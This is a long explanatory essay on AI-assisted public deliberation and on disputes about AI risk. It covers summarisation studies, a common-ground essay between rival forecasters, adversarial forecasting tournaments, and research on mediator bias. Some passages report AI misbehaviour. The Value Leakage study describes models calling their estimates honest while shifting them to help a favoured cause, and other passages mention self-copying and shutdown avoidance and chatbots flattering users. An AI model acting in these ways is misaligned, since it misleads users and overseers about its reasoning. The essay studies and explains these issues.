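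Weinberg (2025) writes in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* that AI tools helped turn long comments into recommendations linked to what participants had written. These links let readers check whether a recommendation misrepresents somebody. He also thinks brief written exchanges can bring out preferences but usually can't resolve difficult trade-offs, and he calls for more representative recruitment and independent evaluation. His criticisms carry some weight because he works with Carnegie California, which helped run the programme.

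The programme's website, Engaged California's *What we heard*, told people in advance that they would "reach a consensus". Participants who expect to reach agreement may be reluctant to say they still object. Marino and Weinberg say the plan is now influencing decisions on moving utilities underground, fire-resistant building standards and faster permits. Officials rebuilding after a huge fire might well have done all three without the plan. A similar burned area that had no consultation would provide a comparison, but would be hard to find.

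### How well models summarise thousands of opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well models read free text, using a collection called DeliberationBank. The researchers asked 300 Americans to each answer ten questions in their own words, on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of the 3,000 opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it.

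General-purpose models then tried to predict these ratings from each person's written opinion. The correlation between a model's ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match. This is partly because people's tastes differ in ways that a written opinion doesn't reveal, so even an ideal judge would fall short of 1. But the low correlation still means that asking a second model whether a summary is fair is a poor substitute for asking the people it describes.

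The researchers therefore trained a small model on 3,600 of the human judgements. Its ratings correlated with people's at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in the same test. They used it to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. The average scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini, so the choice of model made little difference. Scores rose as models received more opinions, then levelled off at about 100 opinions.

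Summaries represented unusual opinions less well than common ones. To identify unusual opinions, the researchers asked 1,000 people on each of two questions whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. On all ten questions, they also used a program to find opinions whose content was rare.

| Opinions compared with the rest | Shortfall in representativeness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
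| People who thought their view was unusual, on how AI had changed their lives | about 0.02 |
| People who thought their view was unusual, on tariffs | up to 0.08 |
| Rare opinions found by the program, all ten questions | 0.036 on average |
| Opinions chosen at random | 0.001 |

The average shortfall of 0.036 equals about 0.3 points on the five-point scale that people used (the conversion to a 0-to-1 score divides by 8). It is small, but it is about half the difference between the best and worst models, and it appeared in all 18 models. It would make the public look slightly more united than it is.

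These scores came from a trained judge, not from the people who held the opinions, and the judge may be worse at recognising rare opinions in a summary, even when they are there. The random comparison rules out an effect of group size, but not this possible error. The two methods also picked out mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. Many who felt that they were in a minority had said ordinary things, while one person who praised AI for help with fermenting kombucha hadn't claimed to be unusual.

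The paper's introduction lists bias from the order of opinions among its findings, but its experiments don't support this. The researchers gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions and compared how well the summaries represented opinions at different positions in the lists. The scores varied without a consistent pattern.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

A consultation can correct a model's mistakes by letting participants vote on what it writes. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe a project that did this between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. More than 100 peace activists took part. Israeli Jews, Palestinians living in Gaza or the West Bank, and Palestinians with Israeli citizenship each had a dialogue of their own, and then all three groups took part in a joint one. Each dialogue had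 four steps:

1. Participants answered open questions anonymously and voted on one another's answers. A program estimated the votes they had not cast.
2. The researchers selected answers with broad support. In the joint dialogue, this meant answers with a high bridging score across the groups.
3. A GPT-4 model removed duplicates and wrote a clear version of each idea, keeping participants' own words where it could. Native speakers and representatives of each side reviewed the results.
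4. All the participants voted on the final statements, with no AI involved in the count.

The second step had a fallback. When researchers calculate the score over many small groups, one wrong estimate can sink a good statement. They therefore also used the method behind Community Notes, the system that adds readers' corrections to posts on X. It predicts person *p*'s vote on statement *s* as

vote ≈ μ + i_p + i_s + f_p × f_s

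The first two terms measure how readily people in general, and this person in particular, agree with statements. The last term is large when the person and the statement lean the same way. The remaining term, *i_s*, measures the statement's appeal regardless of side, and the researchers looked for statements with a high *i_s*.

About 120 people took part in the joint dialogue. Each of its five demands to world leaders won at least 90% support in every group, and each of its five messages to people in the region won at least 84%. The least popular statement was a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements. Even on that statement, at least 71% of pairs of people from different groups would both agree (0.84 × 0.84).

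This is better evidence of existing agreement than people's endorsement of a paragraph by the Habermas Machine. Here participants wrote the original answers and voted for one another's before the model wrote anything, so its prose can't have persuaded them, though the earlier dialogues may have changed some minds. Konya and colleagues report that most people involved initially doubted they would find meaningful common ground, so some participants had probably misjudged the other side. Asking everyone beforehand to predict the other groups' votes would have shown how many.

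When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed the results, they, rather than software, found the project's clearest case of people talking past one another. Israeli Jewish participants had said they would not accept any "justification" of the attack of October 7th, 2023, and some in the group worried that this would prevent anyone from discussing why it had happened. After a few minutes' discussion, the group agreed that justifying the attack meant calling it morally right, explaining it meant describing its causes, and only justification was off limits. A vote on the original wording could have recorded this misunderstanding as a disagreement.

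The participants were peace activists who had volunteered, so we can infer little from their votes about Israelis and Palestinians in general. There was no comparison group, and Konya and colleagues deliberately published only some of the results. They also suspect that bland statements attract support most easily, although Dong, Thorburn and colleagues later found little sign of this in other consultations. The most popular demand was for "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages", which at least 92% of each group supported. Because it combines two demands, the vote doesn't show how either group would have voted on each one alone.

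## How much the parties to disputes about AI harms agree

The peace activists' shared positions were convincing because the activists had voted on each one. Some people who argue about the dangers of AI have gone further and worked out with their opponents what they both believe. These cases are rare and involve unusually patient people, but no model had to infer anyone's position.

### A search for disagreement that failed

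In April 2025, two long pieces about the future of AI came out within two weeks. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Many readers treated them as opposite extremes.

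That July, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. Larsen and Kapoor attended, as did Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had written neither piece. They looked for near-term questions on which the sides strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the wider group together and drafted a joint essay from his conversations with them. Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk in November 2025 and lists eleven points of agreement.

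People mean different things by "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), so the essay first defines it as AI systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, faster and more cheaply.

The definition mattered for the first two points. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI arriving in the next decade would not be normal at all. If asked only whether AI is a normal technology, they would have given opposite answers. With the term defined, their disagreement is no longer about the word "normal" but about whether and when strong AGI will arrive.

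Even on dates, the gap was smaller than the titles suggested. When *AI 2027* came out, the median date for strong AGI was 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. By the time of the joint essay, these had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. So anyone who criticized them for predicting strong AGI in 2027 was criticizing a scenario they considered plausible but faster than they expected. The two sides disagree far more about the long run, since Narayanan and Kapoor think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

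The table sets each of the eleven points beside the disagreement that the essay records about it.

| What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal | Whether anyone could build it in a laboratory, without long experience of the real world |
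| AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much those scores reveal about real work |
| AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | Whether the failures will last ten years or much longer |
| AI will be at least as important as the internet | How much more important |
| Alignment is unsolved | Whether other controls could make up for that |
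| AI must not control critical systems now | Whether it might do so later |
| Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial | Nothing recorded |
| Governments need the expertise to follow the industry | Nothing recorded |
| The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing recorded |
| Very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether AI that improves itself would cause such progress |

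Some of these points are easy to accept. "At least as important as the internet" is a minimum, so a person who expects AI to be about as important as the internet and a person who expects it to be the most important invention in history can both agree with it. The essay's claim about benchmarks is partly about what is *possible* by 2027 or 2028, so accepting that part commits a person to little.

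The policy points are more demanding. Under transparency, the authors want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers better. A company that didn't want auditors could sincerely reject these proposals. Here the two sides give the same answer to a fairly precise question, though for different reasons.

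### Beneath "alignment is unsolved"

Alignment means training AI systems to behave in line with people's values and expectations. Both sides say that nobody has solved it, that current systems will remain misaligned in ways that tests miss, and that people should develop controls that work even on a misaligned system. A program that compared their statements on alignment would find no difference between the two sides.

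The parties disagree about whether those controls are enough. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that controlling AI without aligning it is possible, does not look especially hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. Their original essay, which has the same title, compared the problem to email fraud. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training stop most fraud, without email programs having to refuse to write deceptive messages. AI could have similar safeguards around it, along with audits and monitoring.

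The reply from the other side, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, accepts that controls are important while AI is close to human ability, and says they give people more time. It objects that defences against ordinary criminals don't work against an opponent like Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. An intelligence agency has good computer security but still has to worry that its own employees are working for the enemy. On this view, people facing systems much more capable than themselves would be in the same position, and would need to know that the systems were on their side.

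Splitting the subject into narrower questions shows where the two sides diverge:

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | The authors of *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone solved alignment? | No | No |
| Should people develop controls that work without it? | Yes | Yes |
| Would controls be enough if AI stayed at modest abilities? | Yes | Quite possibly |
| Would they be enough for AI far beyond human ability? | They consider such AI incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition | No |

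In the last row, one side answers the question and the other rejects it. So the dispute about controls depends on a more basic one about how capable AI can become. A mediator that kept asking about safeguards would make no progress, however well it worded its questions.

### Why a middle ground is hard to find

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the two sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation of their own dispute is mainly causal. They hold that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so laws, institutions and slow-changing habits can limit its effects however fast the technology improves. *AI 2027* forecasts that AI that speeds up AI research will overcome such limits. Combining parts of the two accounts may therefore produce contradictory claims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that,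 as a consequence, if they are wrong, they are probably wrong altogether and not just slightly.

The two sides also want to ask different questions. The *AI 2027* team press Narayanan and Kapoor to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, and see it as a weakness that they won't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other side's assumptions. AI that improves itself is a crux for Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, but not for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they think the obstacles to powerful AI lie mostly outside the software.

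In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander responded that nothing about evolution on the African savanna would have pushed human forecasting to its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that his response "mostly talks past us" and answer that they never thought of human ability as biological, since people owe most of it to their tools.

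The complaint is only partly fair. The same response also pointed out that the best forecasters were first pundits, then gifted individuals, then teams with software, and asked why improvement should end there. That argument doesn't depend on biology. Without the phrase "human level", the two sides could still dispute whether an AI system will clearly beat a well-equipped team at predicting elections, so their disagreement is not purely verbal. The disagreement may be small, because the AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may not have much room for improvement.

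The two sides also disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. The AI Futures Project thinks it is spreading fast, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is spreading slowly, and cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% used it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023. Part of the disagreement is over the word "adoption", which can mean having tried a tool or depending on it. But the gap between 76% and 12% is too large to confidently attribute to definitions alone. Asking the same doctors both questions in one survey would help explain it.

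Narayanan and Kapoor have had better results from talking than from exchanging essays. They have taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations in a year, and say people ask "stupid questions" more readily when they know someone will edit the recording before publication. They also think agreeing on policies matters more than agreeing on beliefs.

### When both sides are wrong

Agreement between opponents is not necessarily strong evidence that a claim is true, even though they have reason to find fault with it. An example is the joint essay's fourth point, that in early 2029 the world will probably look basically as it does today, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

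The part about science had failed for mathematics by the end of 2026. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts over an error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly after a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026) describes the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

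An ordinary reader in 2025 would have taken the prediction to rule out an AI settling a famous problem. A defender could say that people chose the problems, or that mathematics isn't a science, but both replies narrow the claim after the event.

The essay's predictions about benchmarks were more accurate. It listed ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, among the benchmarks that AI might master by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

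The two sides were not equally confident in the prediction that failed. The *AI 2027* side agreed with the fourth point "only barely", as the Asterisk essay says. A policymaker who read a summary without that qualification would have thought both sides ruled out such discoveries for three years, when one was close to predicting the opposite. Comparisons of positions should therefore record each side's confidence as well as its answer.

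### Worried and unworried forecasters

The joint essay concerns five people who chose to cooperate, but other researchers have recruited people because they disagreed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament that asked specialists and skilled general forecasters to estimate threats to human survival and rewarded them for sharing their best arguments. After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

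*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a follow-up study of the reasons, held in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks, 22 people read, discussed the issue online and held video calls. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events, and two specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists, referred by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the effective altruism community, a movement in which worry about AI is common. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

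| Median estimate | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

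The third row covers only cognitive performance. Severe harm, in the fourth row, covers extinction, a large fall in population, or very low well-being. So both groups expected very capable AI this century and thought serious harm was fairly likely eventually, but their estimates of when AI would be in charge differed by 405 years.

The similar figures for the next thousand years are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because the question combines several outcomes over a very long period. Two people could both say 35% while one feared extinction in 2040 and the other feared misery in the 28th century, and they would want different things done now.

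Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement about this century. A mediator that treated it as a failure to listen would have been wrong.

The researchers then asked the participants to find cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Settling that question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

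There is a mathematical reason why such numbers tend to be low. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20%. She would move to 30% if testers found the abilities and to 10% if they didn't, and she thinks the two results equally likely. An unworried person puts the risk at 1% and would move to 2% or 0%, also with even odds. The gap between them is now 19 points, and afterwards it will be either 28 or 10. The average is

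(28 + 10) / 2 = 19

so they should expect no convergence at all. Both would learn something, but from the same result, and neither knows in advance which way it will push them. The expected gap shrinks only if they also give different odds for the test result. The Forecasting Research Institute makes a related point, that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the disagreement would probably be smaller already.

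This fits with the failed search at the July 2025 workshop. When people expect much the same things over the next few years, few events in that time could show which of them is right. Their near-term agreement is therefore a reason to expect their long-term disagreement to last.

The groups were also uncertain about different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that demonstrably seeks power. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. One of the more informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that loyalty or trust matters as well as argument.

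The project was small, its referrals came from people sympathetic to one side, and it predates most of the AI systems now in use. But people in exercises like this often change their views only a little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars about joint work with opponents in their fields. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated.

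### Extinction and present harms

Another dispute is about what people should worry about now. Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. If so, people who want action on present harms would have a reason to oppose those who warn of extinction, even if the two groups agreed about every risk.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of immediate social problems or as beneficial. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. Overall, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

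For ordinary readers, worrying about extinction doesn't seem to compete with worrying about bias, so anyone who assumes that a person alarmed about extinction must be indifferent to bias is probably wrong about that person's views. The experiments measured opinions just after people had read some headlines, not how legislators spend their time or how foundations spend their money. Time and money are limited in a way that worry is not, so two people might share both concerns and still disagree about which one should get the next research grant.

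The parties may agree more about remedies than about priorities. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the extinction scenarios, but they recommend resilience against potentially catastrophic risks. By resilience they mean institutions that can absorb and respond to shocks. They now say they should have recommended it more clearly for diffuse risks too, such as the harm that flattering chatbots do to some users' mental health.

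### Who wants to hand decisions to AI?

In the cases so far, people had time to compare their positions. In a public dispute in November 2026, they did so through the press. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that unnamed sources described a view as common inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The view was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The sources said some employees had reached a consensus that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to it.

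Executives at other companies had been speaking against this idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said he opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that he wants AI to answer to legitimate democratic processes, and would slow or stop some uses that threatened severe job losses or let AI build its successors without adequate supervision. Axios told Castro that it stood by its reporting.

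Whether anyone misstated Amodei's position depends on which sentence one checks. Axios's headline referred to "surrendering human free will", which he flatly denies wanting. The body of the article made a milder claim about *some* decision-making power, and attributed that view mainly to employees. Amodei's denial shows that the headline misstates his own view, but it doesn't show what his employees think, and they may well disagree with him.

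The article also listed statements by Amodei himself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address them. The table compares these statements with the distinction he drew.

| What Amodei had said, according to Mills | Task or government? |
|---|---|
| In safety-critical cases, people will want to turn decisions over to AI | Mostly tasks, such as driving |
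| Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first | A task, but one that involves deciding who dies |
| AI systems could lead research and give orders to human scientists | Somewhere in between |
| In one possible economy, AI could distribute resources according to what it thinks worth rewarding | Closer to government, though he offered it as a possibility and said human values could shape it |

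The first two rows are compatible with his denial. The last is harder to reconcile with it, though describing a possible economy is not the same as recommending it. Mills also reports that he said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions.

Some critics reject the denial. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism* that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Lovely (2026) makes a different objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which would apply even if Axios had misread Amodei completely: a company racing to replace human work cannot claim to be democratic when nobody voted for that.

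Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei in turn accused his rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without making different products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. All the executives have commercial reasons to appear to side with the public. Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before, and its rivals gain if voters think it alone wants machines in charge.

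Altman and Amodei, though rivals, gave almost the same answer on the broadest question, whether to hand control to AI. Altman had called gradually handing over society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same words about handing over government. Castro suggests that the division may be narrower in practice than the rhetoric implies. But both men were rejecting a general idea. None of the executives has said in comparable detail whether a person should approve each strike by a weapon, or how much supervision is enough when AI develops its successor, and they may differ on both.

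The reports also don't distinguish predicting a handover from recommending one. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that "people don't always think it's good". The concerned forecasters of 2023, for example, expected AI to become the main force shaping the future by 2045 and thought this could well be a catastrophe. A reader who misses this distinction will mistake people who fear a handover for its supporters.

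In the joint essay, a claim limited to the present could cause similar confusion. All its authors say that *current* AI should not control critical systems or government decisions. In a footnote, those who wrote *AI 2027* add that it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI one day, after rigorous proof that the systems are aligned or under adequate control. Quoting either passage alone would misrepresent them, as opposed to any handover in the first case and as advocates in the second.

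We don't know how many people at Anthropic hold the view that Axios described, because its sources are anonymous and Amodei spoke for himself. An anonymous staff survey could measure this by asking whether an elected government should keep the power to overrule an AI system that makes better decisions than the government does and, separately, whether governments will keep that power.

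## Whether AI mediation would improve or distort the argument about AI harms

An anonymous survey could establish what Anthropic's staff think about a handover, but the public argument about AI harms has millions of participants and no list of who they are. Some researchers think language models could mediate an argument of that size. Others have found that the models narrow the range of arguments and tend to favour the companies that built them.

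### The hopeful case

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should support public deliberation at scale, partly because it is cheap. A citizens' assembly, in which residents study a question together and make recommendations, usually has 50 to 200 members because facilitators, venues and the members' time cost money. A language model can prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of comments and discourage abuse, and each extra participant adds little to the computing cost.

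They also think AI could correct mistaken beliefs about what other people's positions are. In one experiment they cite, people who saw accurate charts of what others thought became more likely to agree across party lines and to act together. Enríquez and colleagues attribute this to information rather than persuasion, because people were correcting their beliefs about their opponents.

Their third hope is that AI will reveal policies that opponents already agree on. They prefer software that finds agreement among positions people have stated to a model that writes a consensus statement for them, because the latter may replace people's judgement with the model's.

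The cost argument is strong for reading and sorting, which had been a bottleneck in consultations like Bowling Green's, but weaker for deliberation, which mostly uses people's time. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, spent more than 1,000 hours in total discussing how their local government should use AI. That is an average of more than 25 hours each, and a free facilitator would not have saved them much of that time. Finding a false disagreement takes far less time, because two people may only have to answer a few precise questions, so cheap mediation can help most there.

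The charts are good evidence that correcting misattributed positions can help. But they need accurate figures for what people think, from surveys or votes rather than a model's guesses. They would also do little for the sceptical and worried forecasters of 2023, who could already summarise each other's arguments well. The wider public probably has more to gain, since someone who thinks that people worried about extinction don't care about biased decisions could learn otherwise from a chart.

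The joint essay in *Asterisk* includes some shared policies that its writers found without a model's help, and the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders found theirs by voting. A model could help far more people find policies they share. However, Enríquez and colleagues concede that the evidence shows AI tools working in carefully designed settings, not reliably everywhere.

A model that asked people to spell out their own supporting arguments, without adding information, made their positions less extreme. This may be good for civility, but an extreme position on AI risk could be correct. If a mediator moved someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.1% toward the middle, they would disagree less, but their estimates might not be more accurate.

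### Reporting agreement too early

Simulated groups agree too readily, as the card-puzzle experiments showed, and models also seem to soften criticism when they write. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compares sentences in which scientists cited earlier work with replacements written by six language models. Of the scientists' citations, 21% supported the earlier work, 19% contrasted with it and the rest only mentioned it. Five of the six models wrote more supporting citations than the scientists, up to 40.6%, and all six wrote fewer contrasting ones, down to 10.7%. Three people who labelled sentences by hand found the same trend, so it isn't an error made by the program that classified the citations.

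The models had to fill in missing content, so the result does not show that they would misreport a criticism included in their input. But a mediator drafting a joint statement does something similar when it has to supply wording that neither side used.

A mediator may also lean toward agreement because agreement seems good. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether a model's idea of a good outcome affects its factual answers. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet: if the estimate came out above a threshold, money would go to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. In half the tests, the two causes were swapped. If *p* is the share of estimates that landed on the side of the good cause, then

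bias = 2 × (p − 0.5)

A model that ignored the bet would score 0. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning about 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, meaning 58% of its estimates did. Claude models often described their estimate as honest in their reasoning while revising it until it crossed the threshold.

Nobody has run the equivalent test on agreement, in which a model is told that a "yes" would end a quarrel and then judges whether the two people agree. The giraffe results are a reason to run it, and a reason not to tell a mediator how its finding will be used.

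Flattery could also mislead people about whether a mediator is neutral. Enríquez and colleagues report that chatbots that validate users' beliefs make those beliefs more extreme, and that users consider such chatbots unbiased. If a mediator talked to A and B separately and flattered both, each might leave thinking that a neutral party had taken their side. So a high satisfaction score would not be evidence that the mediator was fair.

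Losing minority views would make people appear to agree more than they do, and tests on large consultations have found a small loss of this kind in every model.

### Narrowing the range of arguments

Models might also reduce disagreement by making what people say less varied. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used 195 *New York Times* debates, in which several invited writers had answered the same question, and 61 longer *Boston Review* forums. Five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax) wrote essays on the same questions. A language model then extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped.

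An argument is unique if nobody else in the group makes one that overlaps with it. Arguments look more unusual in small groups, so Kim and colleagues calculated how often each would be unique in a random sample of a fixed size. For an argument that overlaps with *d* others in a group of *n*, the chance of its being unique in a sample of *m* is

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If one of nine writers makes an argument that one other writer shares, its chance of being unique in a sample of five is C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70, or one half. The score for a group is the average over its arguments.

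In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but no longer aiming for sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about religious purification or about how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

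Asking each model for a varied set of essays raised the share of unique arguments to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, but many of the new arguments were ones no human writer had made. A typical model reproduced only about half of the distinct human arguments. The five models together reproduced 98.1% of those that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much more varied the human arguments are than the models'. Editors had invited the human writers, presumably to get a range of views, so ordinary commenters would repeat one another more. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's answers to one representative argument, which removed any variation among those answers. They did not measure the quality of the arguments, and some may be common because they are good.

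Kim and colleagues studied models that write essays, not models that summarise what people have written, so their findings bear on mediation mostly indirectly, through people who use a model to draft their comments. They found that models tend to give general, hedged reasons, while people more often give concrete ones. B's worry about losing the app that reads letters aloud is a concrete reason, and it is the best clue to what B thinks A wants. If a model had turned both their posts into calls for balanced regulation, a detector would find agreement that came from the drafting.

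Automatic scoring could make this worse. Kim and colleagues tested six programs that rate the quality of text, some of them trained on human preferences. All six favoured essays with shared arguments over essays with unique ones in 59% to 75% of debates, though one of the twelve comparisons was not statistically significant. An AI mediator that used such a program to choose its statements would tend to drop unusual arguments even if it had read them.

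### How models rate AI itself

An AI mediator in an argument about AI is an example of the technology that people are arguing about. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) ran three experiments on the same 11 models to test whether they favour AI.

In the first experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues asked models 100 questions about the best things to invest in, study, do for a living or start a company in, without mentioning AI. The models gave five ranked suggestions each time. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place (its average rank when it appeared was 1.23). It appeared in nearly all the lists about study and start-ups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investment. The researchers call this prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI should come up. The questions also asked what was best "right now" or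 similar, which may favour fashionable answers.

The second experiment compared models' salary estimates with recorded salaries. The researchers took 2,004 records from American work-visa applications, half for AI jobs and half for other jobs matched by occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. Models estimated each salary from the job's title and other details. They overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

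The researchers then took 495 matched pairs and swapped the titles, leaving every other detail alone. Giving a job the AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.17%. AI jobs in these pairs really did have higher recorded pay, but only by 2.66%. The models therefore exaggerated the premium by

1.1017 / 1.0266 ≈ 1.073

or about 7.3%. One weakness is that the records give the prevailing wage, the standard pay for that kind of job, and not what the employer actually paid. If companies pay AI specialists well above the standard, some of the apparent exaggeration is accurate.

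In the third experiment, models estimated how many degrees and other credentials American college programmes had awarded in a year. The researchers compared 304 annual records for AI programmes with 304 for matched programmes in neighbouring fields, such as computer science and cybersecurity. The error for each record was

log((1 + predicted number) / (1 + actual number))

Adding one to both numbers keeps the ratio defined for the 209 records in which the true number was zero. If a programme awarded 9 degrees and the model predicted 14, the ratio is 15/10, or 1.5. On average, the ratio was 28% higher for AI programmes than for the others (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). When the researchers analysed each year separately, the difference was statistically significant only in 2024.

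All 11 models erred in AI's favour in both the salary and the degree experiments, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident. But these experiments tested advice and estimates, and no model read an argument, reported anybody's position or judged whether two people agreed. The researchers also turned reasoning off or to a minimum where they could. Overrating AI's economic value also differs from playing down its dangers, since a person can think AI is both the best career and the greatest threat.

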